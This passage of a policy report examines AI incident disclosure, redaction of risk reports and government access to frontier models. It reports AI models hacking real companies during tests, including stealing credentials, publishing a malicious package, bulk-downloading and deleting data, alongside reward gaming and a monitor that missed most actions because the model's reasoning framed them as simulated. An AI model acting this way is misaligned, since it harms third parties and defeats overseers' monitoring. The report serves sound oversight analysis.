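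Anthropic took up to three months to discover the first three break-ins and about seven months to discover the fourth. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents wouldn't have shortened these delays, because they don't start until the developer has some knowledge of the incident. A developer that rarely checks its records can meet a 72-hour deadline and still report an incident months after it happened.

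California law probably wouldn't have required a report. Legislators had narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm, and the clause on deceiving the developer probably didn't apply because Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence.

### How Anthropic's account changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said that the models had believed they were in a simulation, and that this belief was arguably reasonable given their instructions.

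Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a much longer assessment published on 9 September (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). It now thought that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting strong evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued their task recklessly. It accepted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements.

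The change is based on experiments with Mythos 5. The model had published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and had then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When there was stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it continued in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These results don't establish exactly what the model "believed", but they are hard to reconcile with an honest mistake.

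Some of the reported facts also changed. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The September assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic had also missed a set of test records in its original search, and found the fourth incident only while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

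The most important addition is a test of whether the offline monitor described in Anthropic's August risk report would have caught the break-ins. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The result is directly relevant to the risk report's claim that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, since the same monitor is meant to catch sabotage. Anthropic says monitors it has built since the incidents catch such behaviour reliably.

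Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without certain alignment training, partly because employees found it much more usable. It now considers leaving out that training a mistake.

### How Meta's incident came out

Meta disclosed far less. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident after The Information, a technology news site, reported it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta said that its model had exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that, according to The Information's sources, the model had also altered the victim's internal environment. Meta promised a report after its investigation, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model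 hacked another company* (2026).

Meta may have kept its first statement short because it knew little at that point, rather than to be evasive. Legal caution would also be understandable, because a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its own breach, according to Claims Journal. But Meta could have given the dates without speculating about the cause. Irregular called the fault the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Anthropic had notified Irregular on 27 July, so it would be useful to know when Irregular warned its other clients, and whether Meta already knew.

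The UK AI Security Institute disclosed a separate case before the developers did. On 4 August, it announced that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its tests.

### What a useful incident disclosure contains

The gaps and corrections in these accounts suggest what an outsider needs:

- *Dates.* The developer should report when the incident happened, when it found out, when it told those affected, and when it told any authority. Otherwise, nobody can distinguish slow detection from slow reporting.
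- *The search.* "We found three incidents" means little unless readers know how many records the developer searched, how it searched them, and which it left out.
- *The model and its safeguards.* Anthropic's models ran without the filters that come with its public products, so the break-ins are weaker evidence about what a customer's copy would do.
- *Actions and damage.* These include stolen or deleted data and how many systems the model reached, even if the victims stay anonymous.
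- *The cause.* The developer should separate what it observed from how it interprets the model's behaviour.
- *Monitoring.* Readers need to know whether existing monitors caught the incident or would have caught it, because this affects the safety case for every model that relies on them.
- *Omissions.* The developer should state what it has withheld, why, and whether anyone outside will see it. Anthropic explained that it was withholding most transcripts to protect the victims, and arranged for METR to investigate.
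- *Remedies and corrections.* Other developers can copy a specific fix, and a dated note lets readers of the first version see what was wrong.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) includes specific remedies. It tells test partners to check that each exercise can be solved, because agents faced with an impossible task tend to look for another way in. It also advises them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may be false.

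A developer can't provide all of this in the first week, and victims and other developers shouldn't have to wait for it. The developer should publish the dates, actions and known damage quickly, and hold back its explanation until somebody has tested it. Anthropic published its July account promptly, but included a reassuring explanation that its own researchers later rejected.

Developers also have problems that harm no one outside the company. In the same August post, Anthropic revealed that it had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February, after the model learned to game its rewards. It had also accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which may teach models to hide that reasoning. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Other developers were presumably building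 similar environments in the spring and could have used these warnings then. None of the state laws would have required Anthropic to publish any of this.

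## Deciding what to withhold

Anthropic withheld most transcripts of its models' break-ins to protect the victims, and few readers would object to that. Other omissions are harder to judge. A developer may decline to disclose how much computing power it used to train a model, how its monitors work, or what the model told a tester about viruses. Publishing these details would harm different people, and some of the harm would last much longer than the rest, even though the developer could call all of them "sensitive".

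### Six grounds for withholding

| Ground | Typical items | Harm claimed | How long it lasts | Do readers need it to judge risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training methods, computing, architecture | Rivals copy the developer's research without paying for it | Until rivals catch up, perhaps a year or two | Sometimes |
| Dangerous information | Steps towards a pathogen, working attack code | Attackers use it against the public | Until somebody fixes the flaw; for a pathogen, perhaps for good | They need the finding, rarely the details |
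| Security | Gaps in monitoring, protection of model weights | Thieves or a misbehaving model get past the defences | Until the developer closes the gap | Often |
| National security | Findings about weapons or government systems | A hostile state gains an advantage | As long as the government decides | Often |
| Test questions | Private benchmarks and their answers | Later models learn the answers, and everyone who relies on the test loses it | Until the developer retires the test | A sample is usually enough |
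| Duties to third parties | Victims' names, customers' data, contract terms | Those people or companies lose privacy or business | Indefinitely for personal data; otherwise as long as the contract lasts | Seldom |

Some trade secrets matter more to safety than others. A model's exact architecture seldom matters to someone assessing whether the model is dangerous, unless the design makes its reasoning harder for people to read. Training methods matter more often. For example, Anthropic revealed that it had accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which readers needed to know to decide how far to trust that reasoning. Readers also need at least a rough figure for training compute, because the state laws and the EU's presumption of systemic risk depend on it.

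Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Describing a safeguard such as a monitor might reveal a vulnerability, but describing alignment training generally will not, so a developer that refuses to describe its alignment training "for security reasons" is probably protecting something commercial and should say so.

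Time limits on withholding matter because developers rarely set any. A developer has good reason to keep a flaw in a monitor secret until it fixes the flaw, but little reason afterwards. Similarly, once a developer has retired a test, it can publish all the questions, and outsiders can then check the old results.

Of a developer's duties to third parties, contracts are the weakest reason to withhold information. The developer chose to sign the confidentiality agreement and could often have negotiated a right to publish. It has stronger reason to protect victims and customers, who never chose to be part of a safety report.

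Of the reasons for withholding information, national security is the hardest for outsiders to check. A government may legally forbid a disclosure, or officials may only ask for discretion, which leaves the developer some choice. The public usually can't tell which has happened.

### What makes something a trade secret

California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets but doesn't define the term, so the general law applies. The definitions in US federal law, California's Civil Code and the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets differ in wording, but they come down to three conditions:

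- People who could profit from the information don't generally know it.
- It has economic value because they don't know it.
- Its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

A recipe for mixing training data would normally qualify as a trade secret. A list of failed methods might also qualify, since a rival could save money by not trying them. Marking a document "confidential" doesn't make its contents a trade secret, and a company can hardly claim that a figure is a trade secret after telling it to journalists.

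Unfavorable safety findings may not qualify as trade secrets, because trade secret law mainly covers information that a competitor could use. If a model deceived its testers, the developer might well gain by keeping quiet, but the gain would come from customers and regulators not knowing.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that health and safety data a company had submitted to register its pesticides could be trade secrets, and that the Constitution protected them as property. The government might owe compensation for publishing data it had promised to keep confidential, but not for data submitted after Congress had changed the law to allow disclosure, because the company then knew the terms. A legislature can therefore probably require AI developers to publish more test results for future models, as long as it gives notice.

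Trade secret law gives a company a claim against people who steal or leak its secrets, but it doesn't stop the company from publishing them itself. A developer that says it "can't" disclose a trade secret usually means that it doesn't want to. That may be sensible, because publication permanently ends the protection.

### How the redaction clauses differ

| | Seoul, paragraph VII | California, New York, Illinois | EU Code |
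|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Increased risk; sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets; the developer's cybersecurity; public safety; US national security; compliance with federal or state law | For the AI Office, national security law only; for the public, also commercial sensitivity and keeping safeguards effective |
| Test | Harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit", at least for commercial information | The redaction is "necessary" | For the AI Office, the law requires the redaction |
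| Explanation | None required | The character of the redaction and its justification, as far as safety and secrecy allow | None required in public summaries |
| Full text | Trusted actors "should" get more detail | The developer keeps it for five years | The AI Office gets it |

The three state clauses have nearly identical wording in AGORA's text of SB 53, the New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026) and the Act published by the Illinois General Assembly. Their term, "trade secrets", is narrower than the Seoul wording's "sensitive commercial information", which could include a launch date or the size of a research team. But the state clauses don't require weighing the secret against the public benefit, as the Seoul test does, so the state laws never oblige a developer to publish a genuine trade secret.

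The word "necessary" sets a strict limit on redactions, if anyone enforces it. A developer that could protect a secret by replacing a number with a range does not need to remove the whole paragraph. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a "compliant" document, and an unjustified redaction would presumably make a document non-compliant. The rule that developers keep the unredacted original for five years seems intended for such a case, since a court could order the developer to produce it.

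However, the duty to explain has a large gap because it covers only redactions. The laws require only *summaries* of risk assessments and their results, and any summary leaves things out. A developer must describe and justify its redactions, but it doesn't have to explain what it left out of the summary.

Some of the six grounds are also missing from the state lists. The clauses protect "the frontier developer's" trade secrets, so they don't obviously cover a private test written by a contractor or a victim's name. The developer would have to argue that some other law forbids it to publish them. New York's original bill handled this better because it listed "appropriate redactions", including those needed to protect the privacy of employees or customers (New York State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*). It would also have given state officials the unredacted version on request,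 according to the law firm ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). The amended law dropped both provisions.

Illinois lets a developer impose security rules on its auditor to protect trade secrets "and confidential business information", but its clause on public redactions mentions only trade secrets. The legislators evidently distinguished between the two. On a plain reading, a developer may stop its auditor from copying a confidential business plan but may not redact it from a document it has to publish.

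The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets different disclosure rules for the regulator and the public. Measure 7.7 commits signatories to sending the AI Office their model reports without redactions, unless national security laws require redactions. Commercial sensitivity is not grounds for redaction, even though the reports contain information that would be highly valuable to competitors. They may include a summary of any new architecture that makes models substantially more efficient, and they describe the techniques the developer plans to use over the next six months. They also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder for a developer to show only flattering examples.

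In return, the AI Office must handle the reports under the AI Act's confidentiality rules, according to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A signatory acting in good faith can also send its report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

### The commercial case, and the objection to it

Rivals copy published training methods, which may have taken the developer years and a great deal of computing to find. A company that publishes when its competitors don't gives away its methods and gets none in return. If the most candid developer is also the most careful, its openness may help less careful ones overtake it, which would be bad even for someone who cares only about safety.

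Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish could also discourage developers from looking closely at their own practices, because they would have to disclose whatever they found. They suggest that outside reviewers can reduce this problem by agreeing to keep their reviews confidential. Some secrecy may therefore lead to better evidence, though only people with access to the reviews would see it.

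The objection is that the company has a stake in the decision. It knows what the hidden text contains and its critics don't, and it gains from silence whether or not its stated reason is true. The gain can be large. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models didn't pose unacceptable risks. Both were aiming for share offerings that might set records. Weeks before a share offering, even an honest employee deciding whether to redact an awkward paragraph can nearly always justify it on the grounds that publishing might help a competitor.

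The two arguments conflict only when rivals want the same information that outsiders need, and mostly they don't. Rivals want to know how to build the model, while outsiders want to know what it did in tests, how close it came to a threshold and whether the safeguards worked. A developer can usually publish test results without revealing how it built the model. The commercial argument therefore seems strong for architecture and data but weak for scores, thresholds and failures. Deciding what to withhold is harder when information about risk can't be separated from information about method, as with alignment training and the design of monitors, but even then the developer has better options than disclosing nothing.

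### Options short of silence

The simplest way to share information while withholding the details is to publish a summary. Anthropic disclosed that staff using Claude Mythos Preview had an average fourfold productivity gain, which gave outsiders some idea of how much AI was speeding up the company's work without describing that work. The weakness of a summary is that the developer chooses what to include.

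A developer can publish a range instead of an exact figure. "Between 60% and 70%" is nearly as useful to a reader as 64%, unless the threshold falls inside the range, at 65% for example. The reader then can't tell whether the result crossed the threshold. A very wide range has the same problem.

Delayed disclosure suits information that becomes less sensitive over time. Charnock and colleagues propose telling auditors and regulators immediately how an internal model is related to public ones, and everyone else a little later. The developer should announce the later date in advance, because delayed disclosures otherwise tend never to happen. An older dispute in New York suggests a default time limit. Companies that submit business records to the state can get an indefinite exemption from disclosure, and a bill supported by Reinvent Albany's *Group Memo of Support for A1410* (2025) would limit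 each exemption to three years, after which the company would have to reapply. Three years is a long time in AI, but none of the redaction clauses above expires. In California, a developer may delete the unredacted original after five years, even if no one outside the company has read it.

In a labelled redaction, the developer removes text but marks where it was and explains why. A good label would be something like "two paragraphs on which actions our monitor does not cover, removed because they would help a model avoid it". Readers learn from this that the monitor has gaps, which is often most of what they need to know.

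A developer can also show the material only to a trusted third party. This protects the secret well but does little for the public unless the developer names the recipient. It works better when the recipient publishes a statement on whether the hidden part supports the conclusion. STREAM already credits developers that handle dangerous details this way. The statement should specify what the recipient saw and for how long, because "we reviewed the report" could mean a week with the evidence or an hour with the redacted paragraphs.

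### Five items from an imagined risk report

Suppose a developer preparing a risk report applies the Seoul test to five items. It uses the stricter reading of paragraph VII, which requires weighing the benefit to society against both kinds of harm.

| Item | Publish | Withhold | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training took 4 × 10^26 operations, a quarter of them in reinforcement learning | "Between 10^26 and 10^27 operations" | The exact total and the split | The range shows which laws apply; the split would mainly help rivals plan their spending |
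| 2. In one transcript, the model corrects a tester's failed attempt to grow a virus | That the model solved the problem, how experts did on it, and whether this crosses a threshold | The transcript, which goes to a government institute | The details could help an attacker for decades and would add little for most readers |
| 3. The monitor caught 62 of 100 planted acts of sabotage, but almost none that the model spread over several days | The 62%, and that the failures follow a pattern | The pattern, until the developer has fixed it, or for six months at most | The pattern is a recipe for evading the monitor; the score is not |
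| 4. The safety team asked for two more weeks of testing, and managers refused because of the launch date | All of it, without names | The names | It is embarrassing, but it reveals no method and helps no attacker |
| 5. A new training method halved the rate of deception in tests | The result now and the method in six months | The method until then | Rivals would copy it, and the public would be better off if they did |

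Item 5 is the hardest to decide. Commercial secrecy is normally justified by the harm of copying, but the Seoul test requires weighing that harm against the benefit to society, which here includes less deceptive models at other companies. The developer still paid for the research and can reasonably ask for a head start. Even a six-month delay is hard to defend if the method only reduced deception, but there would be a case for a longer one if it also made the model much cheaper to train.

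Publishing the 62% in Item 3 gives everybody who relies on the monitor a lot of information. A possible objection is that a would-be saboteur could learn from it that the odds are fair, but they would learn little about what to do. If paragraph VII is read loosely, so that any increase in risk justifies withholding, the developer could withhold even the score. This is a good reason to prefer the stricter reading.

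The state laws would change some of these answers. A developer could probably redact Items 1 and 5 as trade secrets for as long as they remained secret, however much the public would gain from seeing them. None of the permitted grounds for redaction covers Item 4, but the developer could leave it out of the summary.

### Redactions in practice

Real redactions don't always come with reasons as specific as these. The table of contents in Anthropic's February risk report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell from it what the appendix was about or whether it would have mattered. OpenAI did better when it once published a redacted biology question, because readers could at least see what kind of question it was.

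Even a justified redaction can make a developer's claims harder to check. Outsiders lacked most of the break-in transcripts, so they had little evidence for testing Anthropic's first explanation of its models' behaviour, which stood until the company itself withdrew it.

The clearest recent case of developers withholding information because it is dangerous concerns cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

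Four months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two new attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in production, so cryptographers could study the attacks with almost no benefit to criminals. The December findings, which Anthropic withheld, concern cryptography that people rely on now. Danger is the most obvious difference between the two sets of attacks, which makes the company's stated reason for withholding the second easy to believe. Commercial motives would arguably have favoured publication, because breaking a well-known cipher would have brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity.

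The companies did tell the public that the flaws are in the mathematics and have always existed, that they pose no immediate threat to the public, and that they don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards agency. People therefore know to move to the new standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods would add little to that advice and might help attackers a great deal.

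It is less clear that they were right not to name the affected algorithms. Naming them would help a bank with thousands of systems decide which to replace first, but it would also show every well-equipped attacker where to point its own AI. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the statement doesn't reveal whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures is affected, and reports that the currency's price rose briefly and then fell back that day. The newsletter also describes two government notices of 2 December that are hard to reconcile. The National Security Agency, writing alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement from three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the flaw is serious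 but slow to exploit, though outsiders can't check whether it is.

The timelines are the most questionable omission. The statement gives no separate reason for withholding them, and without dates readers can't verify that the companies reported the flaws "promptly". Exact dates might reveal how quickly the models found the weaknesses, which could encourage others to try. A rough timeline, such as "within two weeks of confirming them", would carry much less of that risk.

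An independent check might also have been possible without revealing the method. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog about the July attacks, explains that a full attack that runs in a few hours is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. For a secret attack, a trusted cryptographer could create a key and ask the company to recover it. Subtler results are harder to confirm. Even a computer-checked proof depends on the theorem being stated correctly, which often takes a human expert to judge. The December statement doesn't mention any outside cryptographer who has confirmed the findings, or give a date or condition for publishing them. A natural time to reconsider would be when the move to post-quantum cryptography is complete, although attackers may by then have stored old messages that the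 methods could still decrypt.

### Signs of excessive redaction

ZwillGen advised developers in 2025 to avoid redacting so much that their disclosures lose their value. A reader who can't see the hidden text can still look for signs that a developer has gone too far:

- *The result is missing, not just the method.* Few attackers or rivals can do much with the fact that a model crossed a threshold.
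- *One reason covers everything.* "For security and commercial reasons", applied to a whole chapter, suggests that nobody considered the paragraphs one by one.
- *Good results come as numbers and bad ones as adjectives.* Sensitivity should not depend on whether a score is flattering.
- *The information is available elsewhere.* The developer may have given it to investors or customers, or a competitor may have published the equivalent without apparent harm.
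- *An item has disappeared.* If the developer published a score for its last model and withholds it for the next, it should explain what has become more sensitive.
- *The reason has expired.* Examples are a flaw that the developer has fixed, a test it has retired and a launch that has already happened.
- *Nobody outside has seen the original.* The more a conclusion depends on hidden evidence, the more suspicious this is, particularly if the developer could have shown the evidence to a reviewer at little risk.

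Any one of these may have an innocent explanation, which usually only the developer can give. A reader who finds several in the same report should treat its conclusion as the company's opinion.

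## Passing unpublished information to governments

The public may be reassured to learn that a government has read what a developer removed from a published report. Paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments relies on this when it says that companies "should" give trusted actors, such as their home governments, the details they keep from the public.

Developers mostly give British and American officials access to a model so they can run their own tests, and mostly give the EU's AI Office documents. Testing lets officials check a developer's claims, but only about the dangers they think to test for. A team with two weeks to test a new model might find that it can break into a bank's computer systems, but wouldn't find out that managers had refused the safety staff more time. A document could reveal that if the developer was honest. A government needs both access and documents to judge a safety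 case, and of these three governments only the EU has a legal claim to both.

### What the British, American and European bodies receive

The UK AI Security Institute can't compel developers to give it information or access, but they voluntarily let it test their models, often before release. Anthropic gave it Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that the institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release.

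The institute gets enough access to attack a model's safeguards. In a House of Lords debate, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a peer said that the institute had found ways to bypass the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. Some of these might have let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and the peer complained that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. Anthropic may have fixed some of the flaws and reasonably judged the rest tolerable, so the peer's account doesn't prove that it ignored the findings. But the institute had no power to delay the release.

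The institute publishes some of its findings. In April it described Claude Mythos as "a step up over previous frontier models", according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*. (The institute is not a regulator.) In May it reported that leading models were managing ever longer cyber tasks, with the length they could reliably handle doubling about every five months from late 2024 onwards, a result the AI minister Kanishka Narayan later cited to Parliament (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). A trend like this is useful to the public and reveals little about any one company, because it pools results from many models. But when the institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problem, ran no test or had agreed to keep its findings private.

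Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements didn't cover other frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the tests. Even so, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart published reports on their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to American reviews of their models before release, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

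The EU AI Office gets the fullest documents, because signatories of the Code of Practice send it their model reports with almost no redactions. It can also evaluate models itself.

| Recipient | What it gets | Can it insist? | What protects the material | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models to test, often before release | No | Mainly its agreements with developers, and general law | The findings it chooses to publish |
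| CAISI | Major new models, before and after release | No | Mainly its agreements with developers, and general law | Some test reports, though the earlier agreements didn't provide for any |
| EU AI Office | Frameworks, model reports, incident reports | Yes, under the AI Act | The Act's confidentiality rules | No guaranteed verdict on a model report |

The European rules on protecting the material are the most specific. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, officials may ask only for data they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These limits should reassure developers worried about trade secrets, but the public may never learn whether the AI Office found a model report convincing.

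### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It created another route into the US government, led by security and financial agencies, with NIST only consulted. Section 3 of the order, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days to design an arrangement with these steps:

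1. *Benchmark.* The agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. *Designation.* A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing reaches that level. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
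3. *Access.* The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. *Partners.* The developer and the government together select these partners, who get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. *Release.* The developer releases the model to the partners and, if it wishes, to the public. The order doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or permit.

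A "trusted partner", such as a bank or a power company, gets to use the model, for instance to find and fix flaws in its own software. A trusted actor in the Seoul sense instead receives safety information that the public doesn't get.

Suppose a developer wants to release a covered model to its partners on 1 March 2027. It could give the government access from 30 January. If officials find on 20 February that the model can break into dam control systems, they can warn the developer and start fixing those systems, but they can't use the order to postpone the release.

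The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. Section 3 also does not provide for developers to share a safety case, an account of internal use or the redacted parts of a risk report, so it is much narrower than paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments.

The order is stronger on confidentiality, though, than the Seoul text, which has no rules about what a government may do with the material. Access comes with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure. How much these protect a developer depends on details the order leaves to the agencies. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or another law.

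The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary scheme could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems creates a target for attackers. That risk can give developers a good reason to share as little as possible, even if they trust the officials they deal with.

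The scheme may also not feel entirely voluntary to developers. In June, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The controls were separate from the executive order, but a company that has just had to suspend its best products may hesitate to refuse the government's next request.

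### The unpublished framework

The government finalised the framework in August 2026. The White House had still not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported. By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued federal agencies over it, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The main allegation was that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption. This allegation concerns what the administration could do while the framework is secret, and publishing the framework would be the easiest way to answer it.

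Protect Democracy brought the case under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to produce key documents in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

The order classifies the benchmarking process, with good reason. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and an attacker might learn from them which kinds of hacking worry the government most. These reasons don't apply to the terms on which companies hand over their models. Publishing who may see a model, how long the government keeps it and whether the developer hears the results wouldn't help an attacker.

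The secrecy also makes the developers' own disclosures less informative. A company may truthfully announce that it gave a model to the US government under the framework, but readers can't tell whether the model was tested rigorously for a month or only for an afternoon.

The order gives the NSA director authority both to set the standard for covered models and to decide which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this concentrates authority without outside validation, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch errors. The order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although they get early access to some of the most capable models.

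If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model could reach customers without a review, and if it is too low, developers could lose a month to an unnecessary review. The director must consult other officials, but they advise on the decision and don't check it independently.

Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost but considers this manageable.

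The proposal would probably catch technical mistakes, but it is less convincing as a check on the government. The centres Liu names work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. A centre might well tell the NSA that its benchmark was badly designed, but it would be in a weaker position to tell the public that the director had exempted a favoured company.

### Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

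Around the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing a model before release, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

In its announcement of the model, Anthropic said it was available only to a set of US organisations. The company said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". Neither statement explained why a government tester should have to wait for access along with customers.

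Britain's Cabinet Office said publicly that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", as Jones reported. In private, people in Whitehall and at the institute were more concerned, according to Financial Times sources cited by Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI.

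On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The report made it much harder to believe that Anthropic had made a single decision and not adopted a policy. That had seemed possible because, as The Next Web pointed out, the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only days before Anthropic's choice.

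A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said the United States should go first "because they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic appears to have agreed to the request. It declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

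The American reason has some merit. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, everyone who has it before those flaws are fixed adds some risk of a leak or theft. But the British institute had already tested Mythos models without any reported leak. The delay also leaves British hospitals and banks exposed to the same danger that the White House wanted to protect American ones from. And checking whether American systems are secure does not replace testing the model's safeguards, which the British institute might have found weak.

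The White House reversed course within three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the report the next day. The minister was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan).

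That caution is justified, because the White House made the change after Narayan had reportedly lobbied for it, and the same administration or the next one can reverse it. Under paragraph VIII, developers have to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models, so the system card for each new model should show whether British access has continued.

### The limits of a home-government promise

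Anthropic probably didn't break its Seoul promise by leaving out the institute. Its home government is the United States, and paragraph VII doesn't oblige a company to share anything with a foreign government. The word "including" before "home governments" allows for other recipients without requiring any. Britain had to ask for information even though it co-hosted the summit where companies made the promise and has one of the most experienced testing bodies in the world.

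Because most of the leading signatories are American, the same rule lets the US government largely decide who else sees the unpublished safety information of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. People everywhere use these companies' models and would suffer from a failure, but most of them cannot vote in US elections.

A home government also has mixed motives, since it may want its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals and may want the dangerous capability for itself. Three days after signing the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum directing security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials who need a powerful hacking model for their own work may still judge well whether it is too dangerous to release, but their need for it gives outsiders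 reason to want a second opinion.

The House of Commons science committee had already warned in July that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI, as quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

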